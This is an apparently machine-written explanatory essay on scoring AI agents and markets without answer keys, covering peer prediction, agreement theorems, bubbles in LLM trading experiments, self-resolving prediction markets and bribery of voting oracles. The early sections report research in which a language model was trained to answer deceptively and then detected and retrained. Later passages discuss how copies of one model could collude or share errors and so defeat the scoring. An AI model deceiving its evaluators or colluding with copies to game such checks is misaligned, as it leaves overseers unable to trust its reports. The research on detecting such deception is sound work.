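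Aurélien Baillon and colleagues tested effort more directly, and explained the payments to participants in full. Participants had to guess which of two boxes was correct, and could first do an unpaid task to draw a marble from the correct box. They did the most unpaid work when their pay depended on the correct answer, less when it depended on agreement with other participants' guesses, and least with a fixed fee. But in another of Baillon's studies, a scheme very similar to paying for agreement made no difference to honesty.

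### Tests on language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. A third model, the "expert", predicts one model's answer to a question, first without help and then after reading a second model's answer. The second model's score is how much its answer improves the prediction. Scoring requires no answer key, and the expert doesn't need to be able to answer the question correctly.

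Qiu and colleagues first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give deceptive answers. They then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores, which recovered most of the lost accuracy. The scores came from an expert with 135 million parameters, and retraining on them worked better than retraining on ratings from a 7-billion-parameter judge. In separate tests, models that rated answers directly did worse than chance at detecting deception when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive model was over 100 times the expert's size.

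Small experts may do well because they can't solve the problem themselves and must rely on the answer they read, so a misleading answer does more damage. But this advantage wasn't consistent. When the participants were an honest and a deceptive version of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the honest version scored higher on 80 per cent of questions with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert, 77 per cent with a 1.5-billion one and only 44 per cent with a 3-billion one.

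Peer prediction was also weak at identifying which individual answers were correct. With its best expert, its scores had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness, compared with 0.24 for the 7-billion-parameter judge. When averaged within each subject, peer prediction scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80), barely in the humanities (0.02), and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56).

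The results also depended on how many participants were deceptive. With four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive copies scored worse than honest ones when they were in the minority, but better once they made up half the group. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest copies still scored better at an even split, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Qiu and colleagues say their theorems don't cover collusion. All the models they tested are much less capable than those of late 2026.

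In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) asked a model whether two responses came from the same source, such as the same document. Their score is the share of genuine pairs the model recognises, minus the share of mismatched pairs it wrongly accepts. This resembles Dasgupta and Ghosh's subtraction, and works for free text. When they altered responses to try to fool the evaluator, the score still ranked a faithful pair above a pair with a problematic response 70 to 77 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Models that judged quality directly did so 54 to 67 per cent of the time. The method has a guarantee against agents that distort their own information, but Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge that it can fail if agents add useless shared material, as the inspectors with the invoices do.

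Language models may have this problem even without coordinating, because many of them make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one set of benchmarks and 71 on another, and found that pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody had publicly reported a link between them. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so using better models as inspectors may make their reports less independent.

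In the example above, two copies of one model that are right 60 per cent of the time and always make the same mistakes would earn 0.50. Two independent models that are right 80 per cent of the time would earn 0.18. The copies may be reporting honestly, but a buyer that chose its inspectors by their scores would choose the less accurate pair.

Voting doesn't solve this either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the vote couldn't show which one.

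A buyer that is a language model may also be especially likely to accept mistakes it would have made itself. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that when two sources have the same error rate, a model adopts more errors from the one whose mistakes resemble its own. A buyer agent should therefore prefer an inspector built on a different model, and test it on jobs with known answers to see whether its mistakes differ from the buyer's.

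## What can a price tell agents who do not share beliefs or a description of the world?

A buyer can also learn from people it never hires. If traders bet on whether a garage's repairs will last a year, the price of the bet may reflect what mechanics, rival garages and past customers know, and anyone can see that price for free. How much the buyer learns from it depends on why the traders disagree.

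### Two reasons to disagree

Suppose an asset pays 100 if a repair lasts the year and 0 if it doesn't. Its owner puts the chance of a payout at 0.4, so it values the asset at 40. Another agent puts the chance at 0.7 and values the asset at 70. If they trade at 55, each expects to gain 15.

If the two agents have different priors and no private information, both have a good reason to trade, as in Lipman's example. Learning that the other disagrees gives neither agent new evidence about the repair.

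Now suppose that they share a prior of 0.5 and that each has privately tested the repair. The buyer's test is right 70 per cent of the time and was positive. The owner's test is right 60 per cent of the time and was negative. Their probabilities of a payout are therefore 0.7 and 0.4, as before. But when the buyer offers 55, the owner can infer that the buyer's test was positive, because after a negative result the buyer would have valued the asset at only 30. The positive test multiplies the odds of a payout by 7/3 and the negative one by 2/3, so even odds become 14 to 9, a chance of about 0.61. The asset is therefore worth about 61, and the owner should refuse to sell it for 55.

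A higher price doesn't help. At 65, an owner whose test was positive would refuse to sell, because two positive results would make the asset worth 78. An owner willing to sell at 65 must have had a negative result, so the buyer should refuse. At exactly 61, neither side gains.

A common prior can therefore remove one motive to trade, but others remain. For example, an owner that needs cash this week may accept 55 for an asset it knows is worth 61.

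### Why agents with a common prior can't agree to disagree

Aumann (1976) proved the general result in *Agreeing to Disagree*. If two people have the same prior and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if they are based on different information.

To prove this, suppose it is common knowledge that the buyer's probability is 0.7. Then the buyer's information must lead to 0.7 in every situation consistent with what is common knowledge, so the common prior, averaged over those situations, must also give 0.7. If the owner's probability is also commonly known to be 0.4, the same prior averaged over the same situations must give 0.4, which is a contradiction.

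Two agents can know each other's probabilities for an event and still disagree. In one of Aumann's examples, a four-sided die shows 1, and the event is "the die shows 1 or 4". The first agent learns only that the roll is low (1 or 2), so it puts the chance at 1/2. The second learns only that the roll isn't a 4, so it puts the chance at 1/3. Each can work out the other's number, but the second can't be sure that the first knows its number. As far as the second agent knows, the die might show 3, in which case the first couldn't tell whether the second's number was 1/3 or 1.

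The agents can resolve this disagreement by talking. When the second agent announces 1/3, it becomes common knowledge that the roll isn't a 4. The first agent then repeats its 1/2. If the roll were 3, the first agent's probability would have dropped to 0, so the second agent now knows that the roll is 1 or 2 and moves to 1/2 as well.

Aumann's theorem implies that such exchanges continue until the numbers match, but this can take several rounds, because a probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. Someone who starts out thinking every bias of a coin is equally likely will put the chance of heads at 2/3 whether they have seen one head or three heads and a tail.

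People who respect each other often disagree. Aumann says this might be evidence against common priors, but these people may instead suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

### The no-trade theorem

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, applied similar reasoning to markets. They assume that traders are risk-averse or risk-neutral and have already made every trade that could benefit them all. Each trader then receives private news. If it is common knowledge that everyone is willing to accept a further trade, no one can expect to gain from it, and strictly risk-averse traders won't trade at all.

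Milgrom and Stokey use a one-dollar bet to show how much reasoning this takes. There are five possible situations, and each agent can narrow them down only to one or two. In the third situation, each agent thinks it has a 2/3 chance of winning, so a naive agent accepts the bet. A more careful agent first asks whether the other would accept. It finds that the other would accept in both of the situations it considers possible, so it learns nothing and accepts too.

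Full common knowledge of rationality rules out the bet one situation at a time, starting from the first and the fifth. In the first situation, the second agent knows that it will probably lose, so it refuses. The first agent can't tell the first situation from the second, but if the second agent accepts, they must be in the second situation. That situation favours the second agent, so the first agent should refuse too. The same reasoning, starting from the fifth situation, rules out the fourth. The bet can go ahead only in the third situation, where the odds are exactly even and neither agent expects to gain.

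The theorem holds even if traders have different priors about the payoff, as long as they agree on how to interpret news, that is, on how likely each piece of news would be if the asset were going to pay and if it weren't. Traders with different priors will bet against each other once, but later news gives them no reason to trade again. Continued trading on news therefore requires something else, such as disagreement about how to interpret it.

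### Reading a price change

If traders agree on what news means, even an outsider with a very different prior can learn from the price. Suppose the price of the asset rises from 50 to 80. The implied odds of a payout have risen from 1:1 to 4:1, so the traders' combined news must be four times as likely if the repair will last as if it won't. An outsider who put the chance at 25 per cent, or odds of 1:3, can multiply those odds by four to get 4:3, or 57 per cent.

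Milgrom and Stokey prove that a price change of this kind reflects everything relevant in each trader's private signal, so a trader that has seen the change learns nothing more from its own signal. A trader can interpret the change without knowing the other traders' priors, wealth or tastes. The price level is harder to interpret because it also depends on those things.

However, the theorem also implies that nobody trades on the news, so it is unclear how the news gets into the price. Milgrom and Stokey reply that only a model of how prices form can explain this. Uneasy Money's *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) argues that their assumptions rule out such a model, because every agent can already calculate the equilibrium price.

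The problem is worse when information costs money. Grossman and Stiglitz pointed out in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that if prices always reflected all information, traders who paid for it would earn nothing from it. Suppose an inspection costs 5 and shows for certain whether the repair will last. If the price jumps to 100 or 0 as soon as anyone inspects, the inspector loses 5, so nobody inspects and the price stays at 50. But then a trader that inspected secretly could buy at 50 whenever the news was good and make 25 on average, before subtracting the cost of the inspection.

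In Grossman and Stiglitz's solution, an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", prices reflect only part of what informed traders know, which leaves those traders enough profit to cover their research costs. Somebody has to take the other side of their trades, so economists often assume that some people trade for reasons unrelated to information. *Noise Traders* (Dow and Gorton, 2006) describes these people as agents whose existence theorists have hypothesised. A price can therefore be useful to a buyer that does no research, but only if other traders find research worth paying for.

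### Buying in order to resell

The traders so far have cared about what the asset will pay, but a trader that plans to sell it before it pays out cares about what the next buyer will believe.

In *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, Harrison and Kreps (1978) studied investors who see the same information but never agree on what it implies. In their example, a share pays a dividend of 1 or 0 each period, and everyone's discount factor is 0.75. Two groups of investors have fixed but different views about when the next dividend will come.

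| | After no dividend | After a dividend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a dividend next period, group 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Chance of a dividend next period, group 2 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| Value to group 1 if it holds the share forever | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Value to group 2 if it holds the share forever | 1.45 | 1.91 |
| Equilibrium price | 1.85 | 2.08 |

Group 2 always values the share more highly, so it might seem that group 2 would always hold it and that the price would be 1.45 or 1.91. But after a period without a dividend, group 1 thinks a dividend is more likely than group 2 does. It can buy the share, wait for a dividend, and sell to group 2 for 1.91. This plan is worth 1.75 to group 1, so the price must be at least that high. Group 2 can then plan to sell the share back for 1.75 after a period without a dividend, which makes it worth 2.03 to group 2 today. The two prices push each other up until they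 reach 24/13 and 27/13, or about 1.85 and 2.08. (The paper misprints the second as 2.04.)

Both prices are higher than what anyone in the market thinks the share would be worth if they kept it. A newcomer would be wrong to take 1.85 as anyone's estimate of the future dividends.

The example assumes that investors can't sell short, that is, sell borrowed shares to bet on a fall. Harrison and Kreps think speculation would survive without this assumption but be harder to see. They also assume that everyone correctly foresees the price in every future situation, so investors must agree about future prices even though they will never agree about dividends.

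John Maynard Keynes made a related point in 1936 when he compared professional investment to a newspaper contest. Readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average choice. The contestants try to guess what others will choose, or what others expect others to choose, much like players in the number-guessing games that economists later devised.

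Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, showed that this makes traders rely too heavily on public information, even if they are rational and share a prior. Suppose a public report values an asset at 50, but its true value is 80. Each trader also has a private estimate as accurate as the report, so they give the two equal weight. The errors in the private estimates cancel out, so those estimates average 80 and the traders' average overall estimate is 65.

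A trader that must guess this average knows that everyone has read the report, but only it has seen its own private estimate. Its best guess gives a weight of three quarters to the report and one quarter to its own estimate. The average of these guesses is 57.5, and another round of guessing brings it down to 53.75. If *w* is the weight on private estimates, which is 1/2 here, then after *k* rounds the result is

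(1 − *w*ᵏ) × report + *w*ᵏ × true value

If the price in each period is the average forecast of the next period's price, the price ten periods before the payout will be 50.03. The traders' information points to a value well above 50, but the price reflects hardly any of that information.

This simple version ignores what traders learn from past prices. Allen and colleagues' full model includes that learning, along with random changes in supply. Prices in the full model still differ on average from the traders' average estimate of the asset's value, and they respond more slowly than that estimate when the value changes. Each generation of traders sells to the next before the asset pays out. A trader that could easily wait for the payout would care more about its own estimate. But Allen and colleagues note that long-lived traders also care about short-run prices if they want to spend steadily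 over time.

### Money that nobody redeems

Fiat money, which no issuer promises to exchange for anything else, has value only because people expect others to accept it. Suppose an agent can earn a token by doing a job that costs it 4, then spend the token next period on a job worth 10 to it. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later job is worth 9 today. The agent should accept the token if it thinks the chance that somebody will take it next period is at least 44 per cent.

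If all the agents expect others to accept the token, they will accept it too, and their expectations will be correct. The same is true if they all expect others to refuse it. The token can therefore keep its price indefinitely or be worth nothing, and no fact about the token determines which. The agents need matching expectations about each other, but they don't need verification or a view about the token's underlying value.

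If traders knew which period was the last, nobody would accept the token in that period, and by backward induction nobody would accept it in any earlier one, so the first equilibrium would fail. Harrison and Kreps found a similar condition in their model, where a share that never pays a dividend can have a price of zero, or a positive price that grows by a third every period to offset the discount factor of 0.75. The positive price requires a market without an end. A government that accepts its currency for taxes gives people a reason to hold it that doesn't depend on what other traders will do.

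### When nobody can tell how the traders think

To learn from a price, an agent needs some idea of how other traders turn information into orders. In his paper for the August 2026 Jackson Hole symposium on central banking, Brunnermeier describes what could happen if people lost that understanding.

He distinguishes shared, common and asymmetric understanding. Two parties have shared understanding if they share a description. They have common understanding if it is also common knowledge that they share it, as most economic models assume. Understanding is asymmetric if one party can reliably predict the other's responses, but the other's best model of the first keeps making wrong predictions.

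Brunnermeier's example of asymmetric understanding is move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Professional commentators thought the move was a mistake, and the asymmetry lasted until they could explain why it was strong. Two AI traders don't fit the definition if neither understands the other.

To learn from a price, traders have to infer the news behind it. Brunnermeier argues that this inference fails if the news enters the price through models that nobody can interpret. In the earlier example, the price rose from 50 to 80. Two traders may each have found independent evidence that doubles the odds of a payout, which together would justify a price of 80. Or two copies of the same model may have counted the same piece of evidence twice, in which case the right price is 67. An observer who doesn't know how the traders reason can't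 tell which happened.

Brunnermeier thinks traders with less access to AI might leave the market as a result, and human traders might hesitate to buy during a sudden fall they can't explain. He also expects central banks to learn less from bond prices, which already reflect traders' guesses about what the bank will do. The bank can allow for those guesses only if it knows how the traders reason. To prepare, he proposes separate markets for AI-dominated and slower trading, so that people can still trade if the AI market fails.

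Brunnermeier presents this as a speculative, adverse scenario, not a forecast, and thinks AI's advantages for finance will probably outweigh its risks. He doesn't measure whether AI traders have made any actual market price harder to interpret.

One of Brunnermeier's own examples suggests a limit to the problem. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seven decades before anyone explained how it works, because its effects were stable and people could study them. Similarly, if repairs priced at 80 turn out to last 80 per cent of the time, a buyer could use the price without knowing how it came about. Brunnermeier's answer is that AI agents, unlike aspirin, adapt. A price's track record will be useful only if outcomes arrive faster than the traders change their behaviour.

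Friedrich Hayek's 1945 account of prices suggests another limit. He argued that prices coordinate people who each know only a small part of what is going on, without requiring them to learn the rest. If the price of electricity doubles at six o'clock, a household's agent can run the dishwasher later without knowing whether a power station has failed or the weather has turned cold. An agent that uses a price only as a cost doesn't need to infer what anyone else knows.

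From this perspective, the greater worry is that AI agents may not bring their owners' knowledge into the market at all. An agent that buys electricity for a household may not know that its owner has to drive to work early tomorrow, because the owner has never had to put this into words. If such knowledge doesn't affect the agent's bids, it won't affect the price. The owner also has to trust the agent to bid sensibly without being able to follow its reasoning.

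### Markets in which everyone can calculate the value

In a laboratory, researchers can set an asset's fundamental value and tell every trader how to calculate it. Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams showed in 1988 that people produce bubbles and crashes even then. The traders can all know what the asset is worth, but they lack common knowledge that nobody will pay more than that. Someone who knows that it is worth 14 may therefore pay 20 if they expect to sell it for 25.

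In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of market with language models. Each trader started with four shares and 100 units of cash, and traded for 30 periods. Each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 per period with equal probability, while cash earned 5 per cent interest. At the end, the experimenters bought back each share for 14. At a price of 14, the average dividend of 0.7 also gave a 5 per cent return, so a share's fundamental value was 14 throughout.

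Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each of six models, each with 20 copies of the same model. They told the copies to maximise their own profit but did not tell them who the other traders were. They also ran three mixed markets, each with four copies of every model, and 19 markets with people. The table gives the typical distance between the price and 14, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error they report.

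| Traders | Typical distance from 14 | What the price did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Stayed close to 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Stayed close to 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Fell well below 14, then recovered |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a crash to below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Rose steadily without a crash |
| All six models together | 2.4 | Near 14 in two markets, a bubble in the third |
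| People (average price) | 20.7 | Large bubble |

Henning and colleagues conclude that language models generally price the asset as textbook theory predicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o do, but Henning and colleagues classify Mistral Large, Grok-2 and GPT-3.5 as closest to human behaviour. Even GPT-3.5's prices were much nearer to 14 than people's were, though. Most of the models also forecast the next price more accurately than people did. GPT-4o's average error was 0.04, against 1.54 for people, while GPT-3.5's predictions were 2.41 too high on average.

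Sensible prices may be easier to reach in markets of identical copies. A copy that reasons its way to 14 is trading with others that are likely to reason the same way, even if it doesn't know they are copies. The mixed markets are closer to a world of agents from different developers, and one of the three produced a bubble. Three markets are too few to estimate how often bubbles would occur, and all six models are now several generations old.

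Later work suggests that what agents pay attention to affects whether the price stays near the asset's fundamental value. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), language models predicted the price of an asset with a fundamental value of 60, in markets with one model or several. A language model classified the agents' explanations of their forecasts. In markets with bubbles, agents more often extrapolated recent price movements along a curve and less often relied on their estimate of the fundamental value. In some other markets, the pull of the fundamental value kept the price moving around it, so a full bubble never formed.

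This is a correlation, and a rising price may itself lead agents to stop thinking about fundamental value. One group of runs also had the same pattern of reasoning but did not form bubbles.

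## Can a market settle on its own traders' reports?

When traders care only about what the next buyer will pay, a price can drift far from what the asset is worth. An ordinary prediction market limits this by settling on the facts. A contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a trader who thinks the price is too low can buy the contract, wait, and collect if the event happens. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) points out that settling this way requires a trusted way to turn what happened into an unambiguous result. The difficulty of providing one is called the oracle problem.

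The problem can arise even when everyone can see the facts. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a contract on the Kalshi exchange titled "What will be the top AI model this month?". It would pay out if a particular Claude model was "top-ranked" on 30 April 2026, but the rule didn't name a leaderboard. Leaderboards can disagree on a given day, so the traders lacked a shared description of what they were betting on, and the result depended on which leaderboard the operator chose.

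If nobody will ever inspect a repair, a market on it has no outcome to settle on. Some economists and computer scientists have proposed settling such markets on the traders' own reports.

### Paying for improvement

These proposals build on a device that Robin Hanson introduced in 2003, the market scoring rule. Agents take turns to forecast, each sees the earlier forecasts, and the organiser pays each one for improving on the forecast before it. If *q*ₜ is the new probability that the repair was careful and *q*ₜ₋₁ is the previous one, one version pays, in dollars:

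100 × ln(*q*ₜ / *q*ₜ₋₁) if the repair was careful

100 × ln((1 − *q*ₜ) / (1 − *q*ₜ₋₁)) if it was careless

Suppose the market starts at 50 per cent, and each forecaster has privately run a test that is right 80 per cent of the time. A positive result multiplies the odds of a careful repair by four, and a negative result divides them by four. The table's last column applies to a market without an outcome, which is explained below.

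| Forecaster | Test | Forecast | Pay if careful | Pay if careless | Pay if the last forecast is 98.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Positive | 80% | $47 | −$92 | $45 |
| Second | Positive | 94% | $16 | −$122 | $14 |
| Third | Negative | 80% | −$16 | $122 | −$14 |

The third forecaster still thinks the repair was probably careful, so it will probably lose $16. But it has a 20 per cent chance of gaining $122, which gives it an average profit of about $11. Repeating the second forecast would have earned it nothing.

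The organiser's total bill depends only on the first and last probabilities, because the steps in between cancel out. If the first probability is 50 per cent, the bill can't exceed $69.

### A market without an outcome

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, replace the outcome with the last forecast. Forecasters arrive one at a time, as before. After each report, the market stops with a fixed probability, so nobody knows in advance who will be last. If the last forecast is *r*, an earlier forecaster receives:

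100 × [ *r* ln(*q*ₜ / *q*ₜ₋₁) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*ₜ) / (1 − *q*ₜ₋₁)) ]

This is what an ordinary market would pay on average if the chance of a careful repair were *r*. The last *k* forecasters receive a flat fee because too little new information arrives after their reports to score them fairly.

Suppose the organiser sets *k* to 6 and stops the market with probability 1/16 after each report. The market will receive 16 forecasts on average. In one run, the three forecasters in the table report first. Six more follow, with four positive tests and two negative ones, and the market stops with a final forecast of 98.5 per cent. The organiser uses this figure to calculate the first three forecasters' payments, shown in the last column, and pays the other six the flat fee. Srinivasan and colleagues show that forecasters could trade ordinary contracts in the same market. A contract on a careful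 repair would then pay 98.5 cents instead of $1 or nothing.

The main theorem is that if *k* is large enough, honest reporting is a strict equilibrium. This means that a forecaster loses money on average by misreporting if the others report honestly and believe that earlier forecasters did too.

### Why the last forecaster must know more

An early report is scored against the last forecast but also influences it, so a forecaster may gain by misleading those who follow. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example with two forecasters and a market that starts at 50 per cent. The first forecaster's evidence leads it to a probability of either 49 or 99 per cent, and the second has almost no evidence of its own.

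If the first forecaster believes the probability is 49 per cent and reports that, the second will report close to 49 per cent too, and the formula above will pay the first almost nothing. If the first reports 99 per cent instead, the second will believe it and report about 99 per cent, and the first will earn about $64.

Lying is no longer profitable when the last forecaster has enough independent evidence. In the repair example, suppose the market is at 94 per cent and a forecaster has a positive test. It would earn $2.38 on average by reporting honestly. If only one more forecast followed, it could earn $4.70 by pretending that its test was negative. But if six more followed, the tests behind them would mostly show that the repair was careful, and the forecaster would lose about $10 by lying.

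Srinivasan and colleagues measure a forecaster's influence by Δ, the gap between its honest probability and what it expects the last forecast to be. They prove that

|Δ| ≤ ¼ [ (1 − *η*)/*η* − *η*/(1 − *η*) ] (1 − *δ*)ᵏ

Here *η* is the smallest chance of any test result, whether the repair was careful or careless. The number *δ* measures how well the least informative test distinguishes the two cases, from 0 for a useless test to 1 for a perfect one. For tests that are right 80 per cent of the time, both are 0.2, so each extra forecaster lowers the limit by a fifth.

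Their formula for *k* gives six for the same tests. Direct calculation shows that six are enough in this example until the market reaches about 99.98 per cent. Beyond that, a forecaster with a positive test can gain a cent or two by reporting it as negative, but there is little left to learn.

Hiding early reports from the last forecaster would stop the early forecasters from misleading it, but would give them another reason to misreport. They would expect the last forecaster to lack their evidence, so they would move their reports towards the common prior. This incentive also disappears if the last forecaster has enough evidence of its own. The organiser could therefore run two separate markets and settle each on the other's price, but each price would contain only half of the information.

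### What the forecasters must share

Instead of verification, the theorem relies on several assumptions about the forecasters. One is that they share a common prior, which they need in order to infer each other's evidence from the forecasts. Suppose the first forecaster ran no test but has always believed that 80 per cent of repairs are careful. Later forecasters would mistake its report of 80 per cent for evidence of a positive test. Enough later evidence would outweigh one such mistake, but not a similar mistake by every forecaster. Lehmann notes that respondents in published survey data often have very different priors.

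The forecasters must also be rational and indifferent to risk, and this must be common knowledge. A forecaster who suspects that later ones will follow the crowd should predict what the crowd will say. A cautious forecaster would move the market less than its evidence justifies. In the ordinary market above, for example, the second forecaster risked $122 to gain $16.

Every forecaster must also have some minimum amount of information. If nobody will ever have evidence on a question, the last forecaster will know no more than the first, so its forecast can't stand in for the truth.

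Forecasters may not bother to collect information if they have to pay for it. Suppose a test costs $1. When the current forecast is 50 per cent, running a test raises a forecaster's expected score by about $19, or $13 after allowing for the chance of receiving the flat fee instead. At 98.5 per cent, a test is worth only about 85 cents, so the forecaster does better repeating the previous forecast. The late forecasters, whose evidence is supposed to replace the outcome, therefore have the least reason to collect any. Late forecasters in an ordinary market may stop testing too, but the outcome still determines what the early ones earn. Srinivasan and colleagues leave costly effort to future work.

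The last assumption is that the forecasters' evidence is independent given the truth. For example, if the repair was careful, one mistaken test must not make another more likely. The standard proof that ordinary prediction markets reward honesty also relies on this assumption, but an ordinary market still settles on the truth when the assumption fails.

### Traders that are copies of one model

AI forecasters could easily violate independence. Suppose all nine forecasters are copies of one model that judges 80 per cent of repairs correctly, and they examine the same invoice and photographs. They will be right or wrong together. If each treats the earlier reports as independent evidence, nine positive judgements will bring the odds to 262,144 to 1, although the evidence justifies only 4 to 1. For one repair in five, the market will give the wrong answer a probability close to 1, and the organiser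 will pay the first forecaster about $47 for its mistake.

If the copies know they are copies, they can avoid this overconfidence. The first reports 80 per cent and the others repeat it, since they have nothing to add. The first then earns about $19 whether its judgement is right or wrong, and the organiser learns no more than it would from asking one copy.

Asking traders for their evidence might help. An ordinary price shows what traders believe but not why, so *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes a market in which traders can submit evidence, a forecast or both. A trader might then notice that nine reports all rely on one invoice.

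### Is such a market a bubble?

Lehmann's more basic objection is that a market that pays out its own closing price is a bubble without a fundamental value, so the only reason to expect it to work is that people prefer to tell the truth. He is criticizing a simpler design by the philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij, in which the market stops at a random time and pays the closing price. But the formula used by Srinivasan and colleagues doesn't refer to the repair either.

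Their paper, published before Lehmann's review, contains a partial answer. They accept that their market has uninformative equilibria, but these pay almost nothing, and honest forecasters with real information earn more. If everyone says 70 per cent whatever they know, the first forecaster earns about $8 for moving the market from 50 per cent. The others don't move it further, so they earn only the flat fees.

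This removes the reward for repeating a number, but it doesn't ensure that traders answer the right question. As in Dasgupta and Ghosh's scheme, everyone could swap the labels and earn the same amounts, though Srinivasan and colleagues think forecasters are extremely unlikely to coordinate to do this.

Forecasters could also judge whether the repair looks careful, as the inspectors in the earlier example went by invoice length, and be paid just as much. They might not need to coordinate, because language models that all rate tidy paperwork highly could answer the wrong question by mistake.

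The choice of reference also matters. If the organiser scored each forecaster against the one four places later, forecasters could alternate between 0 and 100 per cent. Each would then contradict the previous forecast but match its reference exactly, so the formula would pay it an infinite amount. Scoring everyone against the same final forecaster prevents this.

The market is also vulnerable to someone who wants it to give a particular answer. In an ordinary market, a trader who pushes the forecast away from the truth loses money when the outcome is known. Here, someone who controls a tenth of the forecasters has about a one in ten chance of controlling the last one, whose report determines what everyone else is paid.

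### Experiments with people

In *Self-resolving information markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) consider the danger that such a market would become Keynes's beauty contest, with traders betting on what other traders will bet. They expect traders to avoid this because the question itself is the only thing that all traders can expect the others to notice, so traders would take it at face value and bet on what they think is true. They argue that stock traders do something similar when they respond to a company's fundamentals because they expect others to do so. In an experiment with six participants, trading was similar whether or not the markets settled on an outcome, but Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams acknowledge that the sample was too small for statistical conclusions.

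In a follow-up also titled *Self-resolving Information Markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij found that the two kinds of market were practically equivalent in average accuracy. Participants traded with play money on the share of black balls in an urn. Each saw the market price and a separate set of draws from the urn. Lehmann points out that very few participants passed a comprehension check, so they may not have realised that one of the markets would be settled without using the real answer. The separate draws also gave participants independent evidence, which copies of one model might not have.

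Lehmann also reviews a 2012 experiment on 78 people by Christian Slamka and colleagues. Three types of self-settling market did slightly worse than an ordinary one. None of the three beat chance on yes-or-no questions, so the participants may have had little information for any market to collect.

In another case, researchers ran a market on which psychology findings would replicate. The replications took much longer than planned, so the researchers paid traders according to the final prices. The market had predicted 75 per cent of the results correctly, and none of the psychologists who took part objected to the change. But the traders had traded believing that real results would determine their pay, so this didn't test self-settlement.

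None of these experiments used the payment rule from Srinivasan and colleagues, who call for empirical tests of it.

### Settling by vote

A market can also let a separate group decide the outcome. Some blockchain markets hold a vote among people who own a particular token, and reward those who vote with the majority. This is output agreement again, so voters do best by choosing the answer they expect others to choose, even if it is false.

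In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described a way to exploit this and credited the idea to Andrew Miller. Suppose the true answer is "yes", and voters in the majority receive 10 each. A briber promises 11 to anyone who votes "no" and ends up in the minority.

| A voter's choice | If most others vote "yes" | If most others vote "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 10 | 0 |
| "No", without the bribe | 0 | 10 |
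| "No", with the bribe | 11 | 10 |

With the bribe on offer, a voter does better by voting "no" whatever the others do. If everyone reasons this way, "no" wins unanimously, and the briber pays nothing because nobody who voted "no" is in the minority. Buterin called this the P + epsilon attack, after the normal reward, P, and the small extra amount, epsilon, that the briber adds.

The briber needs enough money to make the promise believable. With 1,000 voters, as many as 499 could vote "no" and still lose, so the briber might owe 5,489. It could lock this amount in a program that pays out automatically. Voters who could coordinate would have 501 vote "yes" and 499 vote "no". Everyone would then receive at least 10, and the briber would lose the whole 5,489. But the voters would need a way to hold each other to the plan.

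Fining the minority doesn't prevent the attack. If minority voters also lose a deposit of 20, the briber has to promise 31 instead of 11, but a successful attack still costs the briber nothing. Voters may also worry that a false result will reduce the value of their tokens, but that gives a small holder little reason to refuse the bribe, because one vote will hardly ever change the result. A large holder has more influence and more to lose, but may also have a bet on the question. If a false result would cost it $1 million in token value and win it $2 million on the bet, it would gain by voting for the false answer.

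Polymarket, a large prediction market, settles many of its questions through a system called UMA. Someone proposes an outcome, and if others keep disputing it, holders of UMA's token vote. In March 2025, a question about whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April settled as "yes", although the two countries didn't sign a deal until 30 April. In July 2025, a question about whether Volodymyr Zelensky had worn a suit before July settled as "no", although several news outlets had described his outfit at a NATO summit as a suit. Photographs of the outfit were public, so the second dispute was about what counts as a suit.

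*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* studies groups of AI agents as an alternative way to settle markets. Agents with no tokens or bets would have less reason to vote for a false result, but the market's rules would still have to define what counts as a suit.

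## How can agents reason about each other if the reasoning has no starting point?

Voters who are paid for siding with the majority have to guess how the others will vote, while the others are guessing about them. If all the voters have seen a photograph of the suit, they can start from that. Agents without a shared starting point may reason about each other indefinitely without reaching an answer.

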